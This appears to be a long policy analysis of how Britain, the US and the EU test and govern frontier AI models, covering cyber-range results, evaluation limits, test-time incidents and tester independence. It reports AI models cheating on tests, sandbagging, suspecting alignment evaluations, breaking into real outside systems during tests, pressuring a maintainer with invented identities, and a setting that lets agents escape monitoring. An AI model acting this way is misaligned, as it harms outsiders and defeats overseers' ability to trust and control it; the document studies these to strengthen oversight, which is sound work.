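In early September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers, including a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems. Critics quoted in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) replied that Britain also had to rely less on foreign technology. The same day, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that the institute had still not confirmed a meeting requested almost two months earlier, in July. The complaint was minor, but a law establishing the institute could also set out its duties to Parliament.

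On 12 October Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

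Elle Smith's opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) described a much broader power. In her reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and punish those that refused. The bill could cover a model's developer as a critical supplier if an energy company used the model. The two descriptions are compatible, since officials may need to inspect a developer to find out why its agent attacked someone. But a power that ministers justify by incidents can also apply to models that have caused none.

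Smith objected that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause, and that friction might lose Britain early access to American models it needs for cyber-defence. She cited research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the UK had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%, such as data protection rules or commercial choice. If the same causes operate in the EU, the AI Act accounts for at most the remaining four points. Smith's objection about scrutiny is stronger, because much of the clause's effect will depend on secondary legislation.

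Some in the security industry accept mandatory reporting but doubt that it will work by itself. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the success of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined "frontier" and "incident". She also wanted companies to monitor agents as they run. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health portal took months to detect and disclose.

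In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still found ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models and of any power to restrict or halt their deployment. The MPs praised the institute's work and wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation behind it. Their recommendations included targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention. A day earlier, Cavanaugh and Camilleri had warned that the institute's reliance on companies' goodwill threatened its way of working.

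The government's latest position lies between the two views. It is seeking powers in the cyber bill, and Burnham wants international agreement on independent checks, but ministers have not proposed making the institute a regulator. As Smith describes the clause, the government would hold the new powers, so the institute could remain a scientific partner. This resembles the arrangement in aviation, but companies will stay candid with the institute only if ministers say in advance which of its findings they may use against a company.

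### A danger found a week before release

Suppose testers find that a new model can take over the control system of a common type of water-treatment plant, and that a simple trick gets past the model's safeguards. The American developer plans to release the model in a week.

When testing is by consent, the UK institute tells the developer's safety team that day and shows it how to reproduce the attack. It also tells ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre, which can begin to warn water companies. By Wednesday the developer has added a filter, and by Friday the testers have found a way round it. The developer thinks the remaining risk is small because few attackers would find the same route. The minister can call the chief executive and ask for a delay, and the institute can offer to repeat the test with the developer watching. If the developer still refuses to delay, it can release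 the model. The government can publish a warning, but this might help attackers, and the institute could lose access to the next model as a result.

Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators inside the company report to the Commerce Department, and the commerce secretary can block the release. The developer can challenge the decision but faces penalties if it ignores the order. Under the MONITOR Act, the independent testers' finding would count against approval, and the developer could not release the model without approval, even if it disagreed with the finding.

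The AI Office would struggle to act within the week. It might not know about the danger unless the developer or the scientific panel told it. It has to consult the board of member states before running its own evaluation, and it may start a formal dialogue with the developer before requesting a measure. The threat of a fine could persuade the developer to wait, but the Office's strongest powers would probably take effect after release.

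| | UK institute | SAFE AI Act draft | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the danger first? | Institute and developer | Government evaluators and developer | Usually the developer |
| Who decides about Monday? | Developer | Commerce secretary | Developer |
| What if the developer disagrees? | Ministers persuade, warn or publish | Secretary blocks release, developer can appeal | Office investigates, then may restrict the model or fine the developer |

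Where a model is released or used matters as much as the form of the legal power. Even if Britain could block the model at home, the company could release it in the United States, and an attacker there could still reach a British water plant. The British government needs early warning of this danger and an American government willing to act, so a purely domestic veto would not be worth losing the developer's cooperation. A domestic veto would be worth much more for an agent that a British hospital is about to install.

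The testers may also be wrong, perhaps because the simulated plant lacked an alarm that real plants have. If the regulator needs the developer's consent, the developer can still release the model and lose nothing. If the regulator can block the release, defenders may wait months for a useful tool, because the public will blame an official for a poisoned reservoir but is unlikely to notice the harm from an unnecessary delay. A legislator could limit this bias towards blocking by making the first order expire after, say, 14 days unless a second team reproduced the result. In the water-plant case, those 14 days would give the developer time to repair the safeguard, and give the plant operators time to protect themselves if the developer could not repair it.

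## Do government tests give evidence that decisions can rest on?

A decision about whether to delay a release is only as good as the test behind it, whoever has the legal power to make that decision. The British government already uses the UK institute's tests to inform policy, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

A success in a test is stronger evidence than a failure. When a model breaks into a network, the testers know it can do at least that, but a failure may only reflect the limits of their tools or budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a success as a lower bound on capability, and warns that it is unclear how far a skill carries over to other settings.

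### Longer tasks and a harder network

The institute measures hacking ability partly by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the horizon for 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

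If the horizon doubles every T months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12 / T)

A doubling time of eight months means 2.8-fold growth a year, and one of 4.7 months means 5.9-fold growth, so the revision roughly doubled the annual growth that a planner should expect. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, and the AI Security Institute could not tell whether this was a single jump or a new rate of progress. Models are clearly improving. The institute reports that by late 2025 they completed half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. But the growth rate is too uncertain to predict when they will reach a particular level.

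On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. Unlike The Last Ones, which imitated a weakly defended company, Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The models began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to take over the research department's administrator account (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

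| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), which also reports that an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Some headlines reported that GPT-6.2 Astra needed five hours, which is about a third of its median time.

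Twelve runs are enough here, because a model that solved the network only three times in four would have about a 3% chance of solving it 12 times in a row. The implications for real companies are less certain. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. One standard Windows protection was off because it clashed with the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates.

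The designers also missed a mistake in the router's settings that gave the models a better starting position than intended. Real networks contain such mistakes too, and the models exploited this one, but nobody knows whether they would have solved the network as designed.

A commercial test suggests a smaller improvement between models. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave two of them 226 challenges on real systems, without planted flaws or hints about where to look. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for which Irregular worked with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Neither solved any at the highest level of difficulty. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. A test on a single network is either passed or failed, so a small improvement can look large. A large set of graded tasks is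 better for measuring the size of an improvement, while a whole network can show whether a model can combine separate skills into an attack.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. The evidence is strong enough to justify that advice, because if the warning proves exaggerated, companies will have spent some money on security they probably needed anyway.

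### The lag of open-weight models

AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking comes from two kinds of test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the first, a set of 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In the second test, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far in ten runs as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier.

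The range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was already behind the frontier. Defenders have to prepare for the best open-weight model, so the headline figure is the useful one, but it describes one model at one time. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, and the institute regards its comparison on networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

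Lower prices may shorten the lag further. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would help if the model sometimes succeeds by luck, but not if it lacks a necessary skill.

Officials would most like to know when anyone will be able to download a model as capable as Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which the institute tested in April. Adding the lag of four to seven months gives a date between August and November 2026. However, the institute warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat that jump in capability. In a preliminary test with the US centre in July, it found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models. Officials can reasonably plan around the lag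 as long as testers measure it again after each major open-weight release.

### Experiments on people

In cyber tests the model acts alone, but the danger in persuasion and biology usually depends on what a person does after using the model, so researchers have to recruit participants for those tests.

The institute's largest published experiments of this kind appeared in *Science* in December 2025, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models and measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular strategy made it up to 27% more persuasive. Adapting the arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

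This evidence is unusually direct, because the researchers measured changes of opinion rather than a proxy. It is also useful to regulators, because it suggests that how a company trains and instructs a chatbot matters more than how much the chatbot knows about each user. But the experiments show only how a model can influence people who keep reading. The participants had agreed to take part in a conversation, whereas voters at home can close the chat, so a campaign would first have to get them to keep reading.

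In its 2025 trends report, the AI Security Institute also found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus when they had an AI model as when they had only the internet. Carrying out such a plan also requires laboratory skill. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the work of recreating a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

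Only four or five people in each group finished, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and it used models from mid-2025. The two results are compatible if most novices fail in the lab because they lack manual skill rather than written advice. A government that had seen only the first result would probably overestimate how many people AI had brought close to making a weapon, while one that had seen only the second might miss that AI helps people who already have the manual skill.

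### Why a low score is weak evidence

A model may score low because testers let it use too few tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, 29 times the limit of 2.5 million that the institute had set when it estimated time horizons. With that limit, the testers would almost certainly have recorded repeated failures and might have told ministers that hardened networks were safe for now. The institute thinks that a higher token limit, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could each improve even on the actual result.

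Developers also change their models. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. An earlier version had solved it in 3, though that difference could be chance. The later version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts. An official who relied on a test of the earlier version would have missed this success.

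Testers are also short of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say developers are giving them far less time before release, and that the cost of computing is rising. Testers with less time will try fewer ways of drawing out a model's skills, so their results will tend to understate what it can do.

A reassuring result therefore depends on assumptions, and *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that testers should state them when a test is used in regulation. For a cyber test, they would have to explain why they think that they considered the important kinds of attack, that the tasks are a fair substitute for those attacks, and that a determined criminal could not get more out of the model than they did. If they can't defend one of these assumptions, the minister knows which part of the reassurance to discount.

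### Saturated tests and cheating

A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. Its results still show that these models can do the tasks, but no longer show which model is stronger or how fast they are improving. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came close to 100% on the institute's short cyber tasks, so testers had to build harder ones. Those may soon be saturated too. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected Zero Energy, one of the harder tests, to hold out "for a lot longer".

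Tests can last longer if they use real software with undiscovered flaws. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that many older tests depend on documented flaws or published solutions, so a high score may partly reflect what a model has read. Finding a new flaw in real software is better evidence of skill. But a list of such discoveries is hard to reproduce and doesn't allow a fair comparison between models, so testers still need a fixed set of targets and goals.

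Cheating can make a score misleadingly high, for example when a task is meant to measure skill at finding software flaws and the model gets the answer another way. The institute found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one study used shortcuts or prohibited actions instead of the intended solution, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. But a real attacker doesn't have to follow rules either, and the shortcut may itself show a dangerous skill. Testers should therefore read the record of each run and report success by the intended route separately from success by any route.

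### How a real network differs

Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute began building its own networks because public hacking puzzles were too simple, unrealistic and poor at representing intruder detection. Zero Energy is much more realistic than those puzzles, but it still lacks a defender, which is its most important omission. A model that spends 15 hours trying things inside a company's network may set off alarms, and a competent security team would then cut it off.

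In other ways, real companies may be easier targets. Zero Energy has no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old machines that build up in a large organisation. It also lacks the cloud services that most organisations use, so its weaknesses differ from those of a typical company. The result could therefore overstate or understate the danger to a particular business.

The institute could narrow the gap by repeating the test, first with an average security team on duty and then with an excellent one. If GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded against the average team, most companies would have reason to worry. If a basic team stopped it every time, spending on monitoring would look like better value than trying to restrict the model.

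Testers can also work on real systems that they own. The AI Security Institute had models look for faults in a copy of its research platform, and it reports that the Government Cyber Coordination Centre has published a similar exercise. This is strong evidence that models can help defenders, who can give the models access and information. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because attackers usually start with less access and information.

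### Models that suspect a test

In December 2026 the institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The institute's directors gave the prime minister a figure of 85% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that the problem is not confined to one company. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, and such models may give the answers that evaluators expect.

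Given the 96% figure, the testers can no longer assume that Mythos 5.2 will behave with users as it did in the tests. The figure doesn't mean that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, since a model can consider that possibility, dismiss it and act as it would have anyway.

A worst case shows how much evidence they might lose. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 alignment tests without misbehaving. If all of them are informative, the standard rule for rare failures (3 divided by the number of tests) puts the failure rate below about 0.3%. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the 40 cases in which it did not are informative, and the limit becomes

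3 / 40 = 7.5%

The same 1,000 tests are then 25 times less reassuring. Even this may be too optimistic, because a model might suspect it is being tested without mentioning it, and the 40 cases may be the ones that gave it the least incentive to misbehave.

Suspicion affects tests of capability less. A model that took over Zero Energy can do so, whatever it believed at the time. The exception is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. The institute tried ten ways of detecting this in an exercise where one team trained models to hide their abilities, and a second team could not reliably identify those models. A high score is therefore still good evidence of ability, but sandbagging adds another reason to doubt a low one.

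More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In April 2026, an AI agent inside one of the institute's closed test systems worked out which organisation was running it, despite precautions, and inferred the identity of a human operator. Researchers can also study how a model behaves in ordinary use, where there is no test to detect, but only the developer has the records this requires.

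### When a test harms outsiders

A model that mistakes a real system for part of a test can also be dangerous. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Operators had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. In July, OpenAI's models also breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during safety testing.

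The UK institute also had an accident in the same month, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). It ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

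Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. This rate of about one in five can't be used to predict its behaviour elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task, though agents broke the limits in other runs too. The institute could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

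The misconduct began on 25 July. The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the 28th and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute then suspended its most dangerous cyber tests and could not resume most of its testing until around the end of September (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By then it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs them.

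These incidents suggest several rules for a national test facility:

- Internet access should be off unless someone can justify it for that particular test. If an agent needs ordinary software tools, the facility can keep copies of them inside the closed system.
- The staff or software watching a test should have the power to stop it at once. A review the next morning is too late to protect anyone outside.
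- Nothing that one agent leaves behind should be visible to the next. This limits the damage, and also keeps the runs independent, which the statistics require.
- Before a test begins, someone should check that the task is solvable within its limits and that the instructions state those limits.
- An outside body should investigate accidents. The institute planned to ask METR, an independent evaluator, to review this one, but a permanent facility shouldn't choose its own investigator each time.

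Tighter containment makes a test less realistic, since a real attacker can use the whole internet, so the facility might miss some dangerous abilities. It can reduce this risk, at some expense, by building a convincing copy of the relevant parts of the internet. It also needs a partner that can take over urgent tests after an accident. Otherwise the government will go without those tests for weeks while companies continue to release models.

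The accident did lead to a useful test. In September the institute simulated opportunities for the same kind of attack and found that GPT-6 Astra took them without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models.

AISI also widened its view of what needs attention to include risks that arise before release. In its guidance of 12 October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it wrote that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks were now emerging during development. A test in the last weeks before release comes too late to address risks from the months in which a developer has already been using the model internally. The guidance is voluntary. AISI wants to work out best practice with developers, and this might later inform formal standards.

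### Which decisions the tests can support

Decisions need stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A false alarm about hospital security wastes some money, but wrongly concluding that a model is safe when it controls the hospital's systems could kill patients. The following judgements apply to the tests as of December 2026.

| Decision | Can it rest on current tests? | Evidence that would change the answer |
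|---|---|---|
| Warn defenders and speed up security work | Yes | Models that solve simulated networks keep failing against ordinary security teams |
| Ask a developer to repair a safeguard that testers broke | Yes | The same attack fails on the version that the public will use |
| Plan around a lag of 4–7 months for open-weight models | Yes, as a rough range | New open-weight models arrive much closer to the frontier, or much further from it |
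| Delay a release because of hacking ability | Sometimes, if the danger is specific and the delay short | Success against a defended network would justify longer delays |
| Restrict a model because of biological risk | Only as a precaution | A larger laboratory trial with current models |
| Declare that a model lacks a dangerous ability | No | Independent teams with much larger budgets also fail to find it |
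| Let a model run critical systems unsupervised | No | Its behaviour in long, monitored use matches its behaviour in tests |

Delaying a release is the most contested decision. Zero Energy shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can defeat strong security on a test network that nobody is monitoring, with the model's safeguards off. A minister who wanted to delay such a model would also need to know how well the safeguards hold up and which real targets resemble the test network. The institute can test the safeguards before a release, and the National Cyber Security Centre can often identify the targets. This evidence could justify delaying a release for a few weeks over a known flaw, but not banning the model indefinitely, because the institute has not measured how much the model would help a human criminal or how often real defenders would stop an attack.

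More tests of the same kind would add little support for declarations of safety. Forecasts would help more. Before each release, the institute could list what it expected people to be able to do with the model, give each item a probability, and check the list a year later. If about 5% of the things it had rated at 5% happened, ministers would have a reason to trust its reassurances as well as its warnings. A few years of such forecasts would also show which tests had failed to predict real harm, so the institute could stop paying for them.

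## Can a programme see inside companies and stay independent?

The UK institute and the research group Apollo had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). When access is voluntary, the company decides how long testers get and what they see. The more a programme learns from this access, the more it stands to lose if the company dislikes its findings. The programme also depends on funding from ministers, who may not welcome bad news about an industry they want to promote.

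### What testers can see

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, so testers can observe its internal activity or train it further to see whether a hidden skill emerges.

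Seeing the probabilities can save testers a lot of work. If a model would give a dangerous one-word answer 2% of the time, a tester who sees only the answers has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never seeing it in 50 tries. A tester with the probabilities can see the 2% straight away. But outsiders can also use the probabilities to work out a model's size and design, which companies keep secret. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access might be enough for a minor update, and white-box access might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

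Even white-box access doesn't show how a company uses a model internally. To address this, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing outside testers inside the company, with much the same access as its own safety staff. METR, a non-profit evaluator, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its researchers spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity that the software labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and changing a single setting would let an agent avoid it. METR thought an outsider would have been very unlikely to notice this.

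| What testers get | What they can find out | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the model and its safeguards treat ordinary users | Dangers before release, and abilities that the safeguards hide |
| A version without safeguards, before release | How much the model could help a determined criminal | Why it behaves as it does |
| Written reasoning | Whether a model failed at a task or declined to do it | Anything the model doesn't write down |
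| The model's internals | Whether more training brings out hidden skills | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Internal data and systems | Whether monitoring works, and how far AI speeds up research | Practices that nobody recorded |
| Staff interviews | How people make decisions, and where they see gaps | Whatever staff are afraid to mention |

Testers need several of these at once so that they can check one against another. For example, an engineer may say that someone reviews every alert, but the logs may include alerts that nobody opened.

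### Agreements without a legal duty

In Britain and the United States, companies have mostly given access by agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let the US institute test major new models before and after release, and to work with it on research into risks and remedies. Google DeepMind expanded its partnership with the UK institute in December 2025, promising to share proprietary models, data and ideas, and to publish joint reports. The UK institute also has an agreement with Microsoft.

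The announcements by the American institute and Google DeepMind include no minimum testing time, no penalty for a company that withholds a model, and no right for testers to publish what they find. The voluntary safety pact that President Trump asked AI companies to join in September 2026 has a similar weakness. ABC News reports that the administration hasn't said how it will check whether companies comply.

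Companies have reasons to limit access even when they have nothing to hide. Testers who see more secrets can leak more, and a court may demand their records. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant.

A company or its government can refuse testers access altogether. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the UK institute in September 2026, and the American government temporarily stopped foreign bodies from testing frontier models. In other cases, testers had access but could not see enough. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate on site for six days. The investigators could study what the model involved had done, but they could not question it, run it again to see whether it would repeat the attack, or look directly at the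 relevant infrastructure data.

A better agreement would settle such matters before a test begins. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, propose that companies give testers any information they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, which the company must share with them. The company could remove sensitive details from the public report, but not findings that merely embarrass it. Testers would publish at least quarterly and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board and, as the practice matures, potentially to a government body as well.

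The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded testers, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has promised continuing access. Continuing access matters because a company that chooses the date of each review can invite testers when it expects a good result. Either chief executive can still withdraw his promise, and neither has to offer the same access to a government.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

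In autumn 2026 METR had much greater access inside Anthropic. METR says it works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, though it isn't a national programme itself. A government tester with similar access would face many of the same problems.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised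 them.

That is a wide range for anyone making policy. A year of progress at Anthropic would equal 16 months at the old pace under the lower figure and 36 months under the higher one. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but was substantially uncertain about this too.

Outsiders can't narrow the range because they can't see the main evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. It listed what it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another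 expert might have reached a different figure.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a real safety concern, because faster progress elsewhere could make the risks worse, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. METR saw the material and could form a view on Anthropic's reason, but the public can't.

Deep access did let METR correct a misleading impression. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research greatly, but by less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the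 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had already criticised a company that gave it access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research.

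Redactions had mattered less in a pilot earlier in the year, in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Redactions probably mattered less because a company can reveal some weaknesses in its monitoring without much harm once it has fixed them, whereas its methods for building the next model remain valuable.

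Anthropic also influenced which questions METR could answer. Halfway through the autumn assessment, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so nobody outside Anthropic knows what the check would have found. A government deciding whether to trust a company's safety promises would want to know how much computing power the company uses for safety.

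### The US centre and the White House

The US centre lost two directors in 2026. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood the job to be temporary, and the government expected to name a new director within weeks (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the head of NIST was still filling in as director.

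By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked at the centre.

White House involvement had begun earlier. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that around April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. The three senior officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would report to the two men.

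Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that might hurt the technology industry, though none of these reports shows that it has. The missing safety reports are a greater concern, because the public has lost information whatever the cause. The cause might be political pressure, the loss of two directors, or too much work for a small staff. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

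There is also a case for bringing the centre closer to the president. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, and some people think a higher profile could bring it more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. The centre helps test frontier models before deployment, and its warnings are of little use unless they reach the people who decide what to do about a dangerous model.

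Britain's experience gives this argument some support. Since the UK institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the prime minister has quoted its directors' warning to MPs, and the institute has continued to publish unwelcome test results. So a programme can be close to ministers and still speak publicly, at least while they want to hear about the risks.

But British ministers can also redirect their institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two changes to its mandate in 15 months and notes that its independence has been questioned during parliamentary scrutiny. The American arrangement has the further problem of being informal. If an official phones the centre and asks it to hold back a report, there may be no record of who asked or why. With a formal reporting line, Congress would at least know whom to question.

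### Gifts, credits and jobs

A programme can also become too close to the companies it tests. Companies have given money to the Alignment Project and promised credits to the AI Biosecurity Lab. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

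Gifts and job offers make influence possible, but they don't prove that it happened. The evidence differs a good deal from case to case:

| Event | Is it evidence of influence? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence | Yes, over what the public could read |
| Anthropic dropped the planned check on computing power | Yes, over which questions METR could answer |
| The US centre stopped publishing safety reports | Possibly, but the cause is unknown |
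| White House officials took a role in managing the centre | Yes, over how it is run, but not over its findings |
| A METR team member received a job offer from Anthropic | No, only of the chance of it |
| OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project | No, only of the chance of it |

The possibility that companies influence testers still matters because such influence may leave no trace. A tester who hopes to see the next model may choose milder words without being asked, and METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Comparing how testers treat donors and other companies wouldn't settle whether this happens, because there are too few frontier developers and their models differ too much.

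Joint research creates a less obvious conflict of interest. The UK institute helps developers improve their safeguards and also tests whether those safeguards work. Its scientists may be slow to see faults in a method they helped to design. The institute could reduce this risk by having people who had no part in the design run the tests, and by disclosing any joint work in the test report.

Banks and their supervisors have dealt with staff moving between them for much longer. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving their job before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar wait before embedded testers can join a developer's competitors, to protect trade secrets. The wait would also have to cover the developer they tested, to protect the test itself. But frontier AI has far fewer specialists than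 banking, and a long ban could put many of them off working for the government.

### What testers should publish

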